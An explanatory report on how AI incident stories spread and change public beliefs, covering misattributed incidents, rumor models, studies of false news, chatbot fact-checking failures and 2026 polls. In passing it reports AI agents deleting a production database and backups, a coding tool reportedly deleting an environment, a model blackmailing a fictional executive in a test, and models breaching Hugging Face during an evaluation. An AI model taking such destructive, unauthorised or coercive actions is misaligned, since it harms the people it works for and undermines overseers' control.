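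Lead Stories placed the videos in a genre of short clips made to go viral, often by exploiting viewers' emotions or curiosity. Some makers did little to hide that the clips were fake. The hashtags included #AIVideo and #surreal, and in one clip the robot scored a soccer goal and celebrated. Once somebody reposts a clip without its hashtags, later viewers can mistake a joke for evidence.

### A deleted television season

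The second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition, vanished from a server. On October 14, 2026, about a month before the premiere, the newspaper Aftonbladet cited anonymous sources who said the production company, Mastiff, had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted the finished edit. According to Örn (2026) in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, written for the news service Omni, the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI. Omni's headline nevertheless stated as fact that an AI agent had erased the season.

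TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Priestley (2026) reported this in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, five days after the first report.

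Meanwhile, the original version spread abroad. On the first day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) put the claim as a question and called it disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, published a day later, opened by saying that an agent had deleted months of work, and only lower down reported that TV4's investigation blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Wang, Alam and colleagues' *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) audited 253 reported agent incidents, and this was one of only two that the sources contradicted.

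TV4 did not publish its server logs, so outsiders have to weigh its account against that of Aftonbladet's unnamed sources. TV4's account is probably more reliable, because its investigators could question the people involved and because it was embarrassing to admit that someone had deleted a season by hand with no working backup.

The first version was believable because a very similar incident had happened six months earlier. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent then wrote an apology, as Farrant (2026) recounted in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*.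 Remembering PocketOS gave people a sound reason to take the Swedish claim seriously, but it could also have led a member of the production crew who found an empty folder to guess that an agent was responsible.

### The outages of November 2026

People made the same guess about a whole week of outages in November. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reviewed the outages and the explanations for them in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

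| Date | Organization | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams, Copilot | A faulty server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix begun in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications; flights stopped for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
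| November 16 | United Airlines | Departures | A system outage |
| November 17 | Apple | Apple Music, App Store | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | An internal classified network | Security patching |

Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", and the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or came from a cyberattack. The AP also reported a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system that month, so it would also have been wrong to assume that everything that month was routine.

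AI did have a part in one of the seven. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and the authorities urged everyone to patch quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the National Security Agency. By Atherton and McGregor's proposed test, AI is arguably implicated, since without those discoveries the agency might not have been patching in such a hurry. Yet no AI system malfunctioned or attacked anything. Somebody who hears that AI took down the agency will worry about rogue software, but the problem was that people had to patch old software faster than they safely could.

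Some writers kept this distinction. Barmann (2026) put "indirectly" in his headline, *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*. Others blurred it. Mathis's title, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026), presupposes that AI drove the outages. The headline of Goldstein's Fortune commentary, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026), includes AI as a parenthetical question, although the line beneath it explains that the outages weren't attacks.

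Seven failures in seven days may or may not share a cause, depending on how often such failures normally happen. If, hypothetically, large organizations averaged three independent failures a week, a week with seven or more would occur by chance about once every 30 weeks. If they averaged two, it would occur about once every four years. News coverage also makes failures seem more clustered than they are, because after a nationwide grounding of flights, reporters will cover a hotel chain's sign-in trouble that they would have ignored a month earlier.

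### Why people blame AI, and why companies deny it

AI is easy to blame when seven networks fail in the same week. It is new, it is used almost everywhere, and its reasoning is hard to inspect, so people can rarely rule it out quickly. The explanation also sounds plausible because AI agents really have deleted databases and broken into outside systems. And people find a single cause more satisfying than seven unrelated faults.

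Blaming AI can also suit the people responsible for a mistake. "The agent did it" makes an error sound novel and unforeseeable, while "I deleted the folder and we hadn't tested the backup" invites questions about competence. Blaming an agent also leaves no accused colleague to dispute the story. The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) records that Sweden's deputy prime minister used a false quotation in a speech in 2025 and apologized. The explanation was that the quotation came from a search with an AI tool. That may well be accurate, since language models do make up quotations, but it moves attention from the person who failed to check the quotation to the software that supplied it. In the television case, nobody has shown that whoever deleted the season started the story about the agent, so the motive there is only a possibility.

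A company that sells AI has an incentive to deny that AI caused an incident. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, denied that agents caused its outage but did not explain what its faulty network fix was for. The denial may still be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same statement from a company that doesn't sell AI.

The sharpest conflict of this kind concerns Amazon. Wang and colleagues cite press reports that an AI coding tool caused a 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon denied that an AI bot had taken down its service and blamed "misconfigured access controls". It had good reason to prefer that explanation because the tool, Kiro, is its own product.

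The two accounts could both be true. Overly loose access controls make a deletion possible, but a person or program still has to carry it out, so Amazon's explanation would fit an outage in which either Kiro or an engineer did the deleting. Amazon's logs should show which it was.

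## Why some incident stories reach large audiences

The false report about the Swedish television season reached international news sites on the day it appeared, while most false reports reach very few people. Mathematicians have tried since the 1960s to predict how far a rumor will spread, and their simplest model gives a precise answer.

### The standard model of rumor

Daley and Kendall published a model of how rumors spread in 1965, and Maki and Thompson produced a variant in 1973. Both divide a population into people who have not heard the rumor, spreaders who are telling it, and people who know it but have stopped telling it. People meet at random, and anyone who hears the rumor from a spreader for the first time becomes a spreader too. A spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumor loses interest and stops telling it.

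Let x be the share of people who have not heard the rumor, s the share spreading it and r the share who have stopped. Belen and Pearce (2004), in *Rumours with general initial conditions*, give equations equivalent to these:

dx/dt = −xs

ds/dt = xs − s(1 − x)

dr/dt = s(1 − x)

Spreaders meet people who have not heard the rumor at the rate xs, and people who have heard it at the rate s(1 − x). The number of spreaders therefore grows until half the population has heard the rumor, then shrinks.

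To find where the process ends, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

ds/dx = 1/x − 2

Integrating gives s = ln x − 2x + C. At the start almost nobody has heard the rumor, so x = 1 and s = 0, which makes C = 2. The rumor ends when s returns to 0, which requires ln x = −2(1 − x), or:

x = exp(−2(1 − x))

One solution is x = 1, which means the rumor never started. The other is x ≈ 0.203, which means about 20% of people never hear the rumor. We can find the second solution by putting a guess into the right-hand side and repeating the step with each result. A guess of 0.5 gives 0.37, then 0.28, 0.24 and 0.22, and the values settle at 0.203.

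The result also has a simple explanation. In Maki and Thompson's version, each spreader stops after one conversation with somebody who already knew the rumor. If a rumor reaches 80% of people, there are therefore about 0.8 conversations per head that pass it on and 0.8 that don't. If those 1.6 conversations per head fall at random, the chance that a given person gets none of them is exp(−1.6), or about 20%, which matches the share of people the rumor misses.

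Belen and Pearce mention that several later papers gave the figure as 0.238 because of a typographic error, which rumor researchers seem to have copied from one another.

A rumor's reach depends on the rules by which it spreads, sometimes in unexpected ways. Belen and Pearce's equation predicts that 20.1% of people would never hear a rumor even if a television report turned 10% of the population into spreaders at once, because the extra spreaders would soon run into one another. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (Rada, Coletti and colleagues, 2020) examines people who pass a rumor on only after hearing it twice. In that case, only about 12% never hear it, and another 25% hear it once and keep quiet. The rumor goes further because a listener who has heard it but isn't repeating it doesn't discourage the person telling it.

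*Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks* (Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues, 2008) models a rumor that people can also forget or tire of without meeting anybody. If spreaders make one contact a day, always pass the rumor to people who haven't heard it, and drop it spontaneously at a rate of 0.5 a day, it reaches about 45% of people. At the threshold of 1 a day or above, it dies out near its source. A story may therefore fail to spread simply because people move on to other topics.

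### Where the model fails online

Nekovee and colleagues point out that a few social media users have an enormous number of connections, and they find that rumors initially spread much faster in such networks than when people mix at random. Yet in simulations reviewed in *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), fewer people eventually hear the rumor, probably because the best-connected people hear it early, soon meet others who already know it, and stop spreading it.

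The stopping rule is also wrong for online stories. In conversation, a spreader notices that the listener already knows the story, but an online post can keep circulating after its author has lost interest in it. Platforms also choose much of what people see. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) reports that accounts a user does not follow supply half or more of the main algorithmic feed on X. It also reports that Facebook users spend only 17% of their time there on friends' content, and Instagram users 7%.

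The 20% figure is therefore not a forecast for an AI story. The model also has no variable for whether the rumor is true, so it can't explain why false stories might spread differently from true ones.

### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known measurements of how differently true and false news spread come from Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) analyzed about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. A cascade is all the shares that descend from one original post. The researchers collected replies that linked to any of six fact-checking sites, identified the tweets those replies answered, and gathered the retweets. The sites agreed with one another on 95 to 98% of their verdicts.

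False claims spread further and faster than true ones. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Popular accounts do not explain the gap, since the people who spread false claims had fewer followers. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, the researchers estimated that a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted. The pattern held when they removed automated accounts.

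They also found that false claims traveled through longer chains of people. This could mean that false claims spread from person to person, while true ones are broadcast to many people at once. If so, a platform could warn users about any story that had come through a long chain, even if no one had checked it (Stanford News, 2021).

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested that interpretation on the same data. Large cascades tend to be deeper than small ones whatever they contain, so Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, and most of the difference in shape disappeared. They concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, and that false news is mainly more "infectious", meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to share it.

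A small difference in how often people reshare a story can greatly change how far it spreads. Suppose, hypothetically, that each post of a true claim leads to 0.5 further shares on average, and each post of a false claim leads to 70% more, or 0.85. The average true claim then gets 2 posts in total, including the original, and the average false claim gets about 6.7. Ten steps from the original post, the false claim has on average about 200 times as many shares (0.85^10 against 0.5^10). Both claims spread in the same way and differ only in their resharing rate.

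DeVerna and colleagues also question the chains, because Twitter's data credits every retweet to the original poster and researchers have to infer who saw the post from whom. Vosoughi's team assumed that people retweet only from accounts they follow. When DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt the cascades under other plausible assumptions, the depths changed, and for cascades of more than about 100 people, two reconstructions typically shared less than a fifth of their links. The number of people in a cascade doesn't depend on these assumptions, so the finding that false cascades are larger is more reliable than any finding about their depth. They also found that most original posts didn't spread at all, with 84,221 of roughly 126,000 receiving no retweets.

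One rumor can also start many cascades, because different people post it separately. In Vosoughi and colleagues' data, a greater share of true rumors than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades. A true story that thousands of people post to small audiences may reach more readers than a false story with one huge cascade. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook found more shares per rumor for true ones, but Vosoughi and colleagues thought it inconclusive because it was smaller than theirs and missed the growth of false news after 2013.

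The finding covers individual cascades, on one platform, of claims that somebody had doubted enough to check, so it does not show that false news generally spreads faster than true news. Ordinary true news that nobody questioned is mostly absent from the data. AI was not among the seven largest topics, but science and urban legends, the two that AI incident stories most resemble, were among those that reached the most people.

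### Sharing before anyone knows the answer

Fact-checkers reach a verdict after most of the sharing has happened. Zubiaga and colleagues studied Twitter conversations about breaking news and found that posts about unresolved rumors drew a burst of retweets in the first few minutes. The burst faded in less than 20 minutes, well before the typical rumor was resolved. In seven of the eight events with enough retweets to analyze, more than half of the retweets were of claims still unresolved. TV4's account of the deleted season emerged about a day after the first report. If sharing followed the same pattern, the first burst was long over by then.

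Zubiaga's team found that people retweeted early posts supporting a rumor the most. Among these, posts about true rumors got more retweets than posts about false ones, the reverse of what Vosoughi and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the samples. Zubiaga's team followed a few news events as they unfolded and picked posts that were already popular, whereas Vosoughi's started from fact checks. During a shooting or a plane crash, many early rumors are accurate news that nobody has confirmed yet.

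The posts themselves gave readers little help in telling true rumors from false ones. In the typical false rumor, about 89% of the posts that took a position offered some evidence before the rumor was resolved, compared with about 85% for true rumors. The researchers counted links, pictures, reasoning and quotations from sources that nobody could check as evidence. People who posted about false rumors also sounded about as certain as those who posted about true ones. A screenshot or a confident tone is therefore weak evidence that an AI incident story is true.

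Prominent accounts did little to counter rumors. Users who supported rumors had a higher ratio of followers to accounts followed than users who challenged them, and 38 of the 42 highest-ranked accounts belonged to news organizations. Posts that denied a rumor got the fewest retweets, even when the rumor was false.

### Why people pass stories on

Vosoughi and colleagues thought novelty might explain why people preferred false claims. They sampled the tweets that about 5,000 users had each seen in the 60 days before sharing a rumor. Software sorted the tweets into 200 topics, which let the researchers measure how far each rumor departed from what the user usually read. False rumors departed further than true ones, and people's replies to them expressed more surprise.

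The researchers did not claim that novelty causes sharing. Their method also measures unusual subject matter rather than new claims. The Swedish story spread even though it closely resembled the PocketOS deletion, which had made news six months earlier. A familiar kind of accident may be novel enough to spread if the victim is unexpected.

Emotion could also matter. Vosoughi and colleagues counted words associated with particular emotions and found more disgust in replies to false rumors, and more sadness, joy and trust in replies to true ones. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* found that the false rumors themselves contained a higher proportion of words expressing disgust, fear and surprise. Cascades of false rumors also lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 for true ones. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) linked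 the spread of fake news on the Chinese platform Weibo to anger, which Vosoughi and colleagues did not list among the emotions that distinguished false rumors on Twitter.

These differences between the replies to true and false rumors are modest, at most about 20 percentage points for surprise and 10 for disgust. Word counts can't recognize sarcasm, and people who reply may feel differently from those who silently retweet. The emotion a story provokes also doesn't show whether it is true. An accurate report that an AI agent wiped a company's database is frightening too, and a reader who dismissed every frightening story would miss it.

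*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that most people aren't thinking mainly about truth when they share news. Apart from propagandists and others acting in bad faith, people who share a false claim either believe it or don't much care whether it is true. Those who believe it have no more reason to share it than anything else they believe, so something else must make false news spread more easily, perhaps that it is more striking. On this view, people share news for the same social reasons that they gossip.

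That argument has to be reconciled with Pezzo and Beckstead's fieldwork, in which belief strongly predicted whether people passed a rumor on. Both could be right if people mostly share things they believe and, among those, choose the most striking. Retweet data cannot settle this, because a retweet looks the same whether the person believed the claim, doubted it or never considered the question. The difference matters because a reminder to think about accuracy might change the behavior of someone who was inattentive but would not change the behavior of someone who didn't care.

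People may have good reason to share a warning even if they doubt it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a coding agent deletes files might sensibly tell a colleague who uses it, since checking a backup takes minutes and losing the files could set them back weeks. This becomes a problem if the colleague repeats the warning without the 10%, because people tend to drop that kind of detail when they retell a story.

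### Outlets, companies and critics

News organizations can make one source look like several. On September 4, 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, published *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*. NewsGuard had asked ten leading AI tools about false claims in the news, and they repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

NewsGuard had given the report to Axios in advance, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) came out the same day. It began by saying that the rate had "doubled", leaving out NewsGuard's "nearly". An entry with the same date in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), carried an AI-generated summary and treated the audit as harm to communities, although it was a test using questions written by NewsGuard's staff. The following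 week the news agency AFP repeated the finding in an article on a different subject, so a reader could have seen the same measurement in four places.

Alarming findings can also benefit the people who publish them. NewsGuard's audit pages invite readers to ask about working with the company, so a high failure rate serves as advertising too. When Anthropic reports that its model blackmailed a fictional executive, it presents itself as careful and its product as powerful. Critics can cite the same result as a reason for regulation, so both companies and critics have reasons to keep such stories in circulation.

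Because of these motives, a story's popularity with both sides is poor evidence that it is true. The motives don't show that a story is false, though. NewsGuard's commercial interest does not make its count wrong, and Anthropic gained little from disclosing the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### Chatbots that repeat viral claims

People increasingly ask a chatbot whether a viral story is true. After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, several chatbots gave badly wrong answers, as AFP reported in The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. Perplexity's account on X wrote that Kirk was alive. Grok described a genuine video of the shooting as an edited joke. It also falsely named a retired Canadian banker as the suspect and wrongly attributed the claim to CNN and The New York Times. Some conspiracy theorists claimed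 that the real footage was AI-generated. Researchers call this tactic the liar's dividend, because convincing fakes make it easier to deny real evidence.

An invented news report claimed that a woman had sued a man for touching her while he saved her from an oncoming car. Its footage came from a real rescue in Cincinnati in 2020. The woman in that case thanked her rescuer and they parted. That's Nonsense's *Man sued for saving woman from being run over?* found that Grok was telling users the lawsuit was real. When the site's writer pressed it with examples, Grok attributed its answers to "viral reports lacking primary verification".

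Chatbots repeat false claims partly because they now search the web and decline fewer questions. In the first hours of a story, a search may find little except false posts. NewsGuard (2025) gave this explanation after its June audit, in which 11 models failed 40% of the time. That figure counts refusals to answer as failures, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35% in August.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The audit used ten claims that NewsGuard chose because they were false and spreading online, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots' answers are false in general. A single claim repeated by every chatbot would raise the rate by ten percentage points.

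In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked these narratives and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Two days earlier, Full Fact (2026) had published a test in which several models repeated false claims about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels.

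State propaganda often recycles narratives that journalists have already rebutted, but a chatbot may find no rebuttal of a new hoax. This may explain some of the difference between the two tests, but not all of it, because the models Full Fact tested still repeated false claims after Full Fact had published fact-checks of them.

A new AI incident story is more like the hoax than the propaganda. On the first day of the Swedish story, a chatbot that searched the web would have found Aftonbladet's report, which relied on anonymous sources, and articles based on it. Its answer might have looked like an independent check, but it would have come from the same report the user was asking about.

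## How incident stories affect public beliefs about AI risk

Millions of people can see a story about AI without changing their minds. A reader who learns that an AI agent erased a company's database might decide that such accidents are common, that they do more damage than expected, that companies can't prevent them, or that the government should step in. A story can change one of these beliefs without changing the others.

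Psychologists and risk researchers have described four ways in which stories change beliefs about danger. All four ideas are older than modern AI.

### Ease of recall

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called availability. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had famous women and less famous men, and others had the reverse. The famous group was always one name smaller, yet 80 of 99 participants said afterward that it was larger.

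Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to danger in 1978 by asking people how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from rare, dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones. They thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many.

A story about an AI agent that deletes a database in nine seconds and then writes an apology is much easier to remember than the many sessions in which agents work without incident. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) reviews research finding that negatively worded headlines attract more readers, which also gives editors a reason to choose such stories. A few incidents could therefore make readers think that agents fail more often than they do.

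It is harder to show that vivid stories make people overestimate risks from AI than risks from tornadoes. Lichtenstein's 1978 study could compare people's guesses with death records, but nobody knows how often AI agents delete data, so a vivid story might just as well correct an estimate that was too low. The study also didn't show that news coverage caused the errors in people's guesses. In 2005, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that deaths among people's own acquaintances explained such estimates better than how often a cause appeared in print.

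### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they were. The ratings fell along two main dimensions, dread and "unknown risk". Dread was high for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom they harmed. Unknown risk was high for hazards that seemed new, invisible or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier the public thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated, while experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely.

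Slovic argued that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, killed nobody at the time but still turned many Americans against nuclear power, because they took it as a warning. The false tip to the Philadelphia police resembles the reactor accident. It did almost no damage, and readers cared about it because of what else an unsupervised model might do.

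The two dimensions explain why the average person fears some hazards more than others. They explain much less about why people differ in their fear of the same hazard, and the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg estimated that they account for only about a fifth of that variation. Slovic's participants also rated hazards in general, so the studies don't show how much a single story changes anyone's view of a risk.

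### Repetition

People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen or heard it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed this in 1977 when they gave students 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart, and asked how likely each was to be true. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the new statements didn't rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

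In 2018 Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found the same effect with invented news headlines. Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate when they saw it again, even a week later. Repetition did not raise the ratings of absurd claims, such as that the Earth is a perfect square.

Someone who read the false report about the Swedish television season on three news sites saw the same anonymous claim three times. The repetition made the claim more familiar without adding evidence, and the claim was plausible enough that familiarity could make it more believable. Still, an increase of half a point on a seven-point scale turns few skeptics into believers, and the effect weakens over the following weeks. These experiments measured whether people thought a statement was true, so they suggest that repetition would make readers more confident that an agent deleted the season,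 but they don't show whether it would also make readers think AI is more dangerous.

### Social amplification

Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed the idea of social amplification of risk in 1988. Reports of an event pass through journalists, scientists, officials and campaigners, who each emphasize some parts and play down others. The public's reaction then has effects such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which make further news. The process can also make a risk seem smaller, as when homeowners ignored radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses.

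The outages of November 2026 followed this pattern. The speculation and the official replies to it each gave reporters something new to publish, but they contained hardly any evidence about why the systems had failed.

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade, in which a belief gains support as it spreads. Some people repeat a claim because so many others seem to believe it, and others go along because disagreeing would make them look callous or foolish. As people hear the claim more often, they recall it more easily and find it more believable. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around a buried chemical dump, where they argued that public alarm went beyond what the evidence supported.

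Both accounts explain past controversies better than they predict new ones. A researcher who picks an episode because it became a national scare will always find something that amplified it. Calling the scare excessive requires knowing the real risk, and people still argue about how dangerous Love Canal was. Social pressure can also suppress true stories. At a company where worrying about AI looks naive, an engineer who saw an agent break out of its test environment may keep quiet.

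### Experiments with news about AI

Some critics say that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening sentences, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets of headlines would differ only in content.

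The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and it stayed higher than concern about catastrophe even among people who had just read about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up, so the shift may have lasted hours or months.

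*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. In a task that took 38 minutes on average, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks and answered survey questions before and after. Afterward, they rated AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to the articles. These readers had no comparison group, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

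The same researchers also tested whether describing AI in human terms matters. They gave 718 other people neutral explanatory articles, half of them edited to say, for instance, that models "think" and "make decisions". On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favored no difference between the versions. This suggests, though only weakly, that retellings of the drone story did little harm by saying the machine "had a mind of its own". But those retellings also left out the points that explained the drone's behavior, which changed the story's substance, and Hou and colleagues concluded that substance probably matters more than style. Pictures may matter even less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 survey experiment, readers of a text about social progress supported AI more than readers of a text about opening Pandora's box, while images of menacing movie robots made no difference.

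*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift at Harvard, where 89 people answered questions before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The people who knew least beforehand shifted most, while self-described experts hardly shifted. The audience had chosen to attend, and no comparison group was assigned to a different talk. Attending an event like this is also a much stronger influence than reading a headline.

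Other studies test which messages persuade people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a negative message about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. The consultancy Engagious, in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), tested a sequence of messages that ran from lost jobs, through the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, to future catastrophe, and reported that it worked with men and women of both ideologies. Because the incident was one part of the sequence, the result doesn't show how much the incident contributed.

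### The same failure, blamed on a person or an algorithm

The closest thing to a test of a misattributed incident is a study about government benefits. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) gave people news articles based on real failures of automated systems. In one, Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and the other half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

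Readers of the algorithm version gave an average rating of 5.32 on a seven-point scale, and readers of the person version gave 4.84. The gap was almost the same, about 0.35 standard deviations, in two further experiments, one with a sample matched to the US population and one with people who worked or had trained in technology. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the person version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference.

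People seemed to generalize because they thought algorithms were much alike. In a further experiment with 502 people, this belief accounted for most of the gap, and knowing more about AI did not reduce it. The gap disappeared when the researchers told readers that the algorithms had little in common.

A false story that blames AI for a human mistake could therefore make people distrust AI systems that had nothing to do with it. The experiments support this only indirectly, because the false version in them blamed a person. They also had no group that read no article, so they measure the difference between the two stories' effects but not how much either story changed people's views.

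Generalizing from one AI failure is sometimes reasonable. Arkansas and Kentucky probably used unrelated software, but thousands of companies may run coding agents on the same language model, and a fault in that model could affect all of them. Someone who read about PocketOS had better reason to worry about another agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 than about the software that calculates unemployment benefits.

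People also draw the wrong lesson when they judge AI by human standards. In experiments summarized in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people inferred too much from AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard. A reader who sees Google's AI recommend glue on pizza may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. A person who gave that advice would probably be bad at most things, but a model that gives it may still be able to break into a computer network.

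None of these experiments presented people with an invented AI incident as fact and then measured their beliefs about AI risk. Most tested forecasts, arguments or slogans. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned reading to AI experts, using two essays, a scenario of the near future and a magazine article about blocking misuse.

The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. One group could read about a real incident, a second about an invented one, and a third about the same invented behavior described as a test, while a fourth could read nothing. Researchers would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. That is 1,600 people in total, fewer than in any of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. The researchers would also have to question people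 again weeks later, which none of the studies described here did.

### What the 2026 polls measured

Polls show whether public opinion moved during a year of prominent incidents, though they can't replace that experiment. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey run with Bentley University. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two waves of interviews, mostly with the same people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* draws on responses from 5,154 adults.

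| Poll | 2026 interviews | Share who say | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Results public by July 29 | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23 | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% |
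| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | They oppose new data centers nearby | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% |
| Rutgers | July 5–August 1 | They are angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% |

Most of these numbers got worse for AI, but the timing of the polls gives little basis for crediting the OpenAI incident. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible, a week after Hugging Face had announced the breach without naming them. Quinnipiac finished polling four months before the disclosure, and Annenberg finished two days before it. Rutgers dates its latest results to August 2026, but 16 of its 28 days of interviews came before the disclosure. Gallup's publication date doesn't show when it asked the questions.

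In 2023, 40% of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, so the 39% in 2026 is a return to an earlier level. This complicates the idea that public opinion soured suddenly. Among adults under 30, however, the share who said this rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

### Why a poll can't credit one story

Even if polls taken just before and just after an incident showed a shift in opinion, the shift could have several explanations, including growing worry about jobs. The share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over ten years, up from 73%. People who had come to fear for their livelihoods would probably rate AI worse even if they had never heard of a rogue agent.

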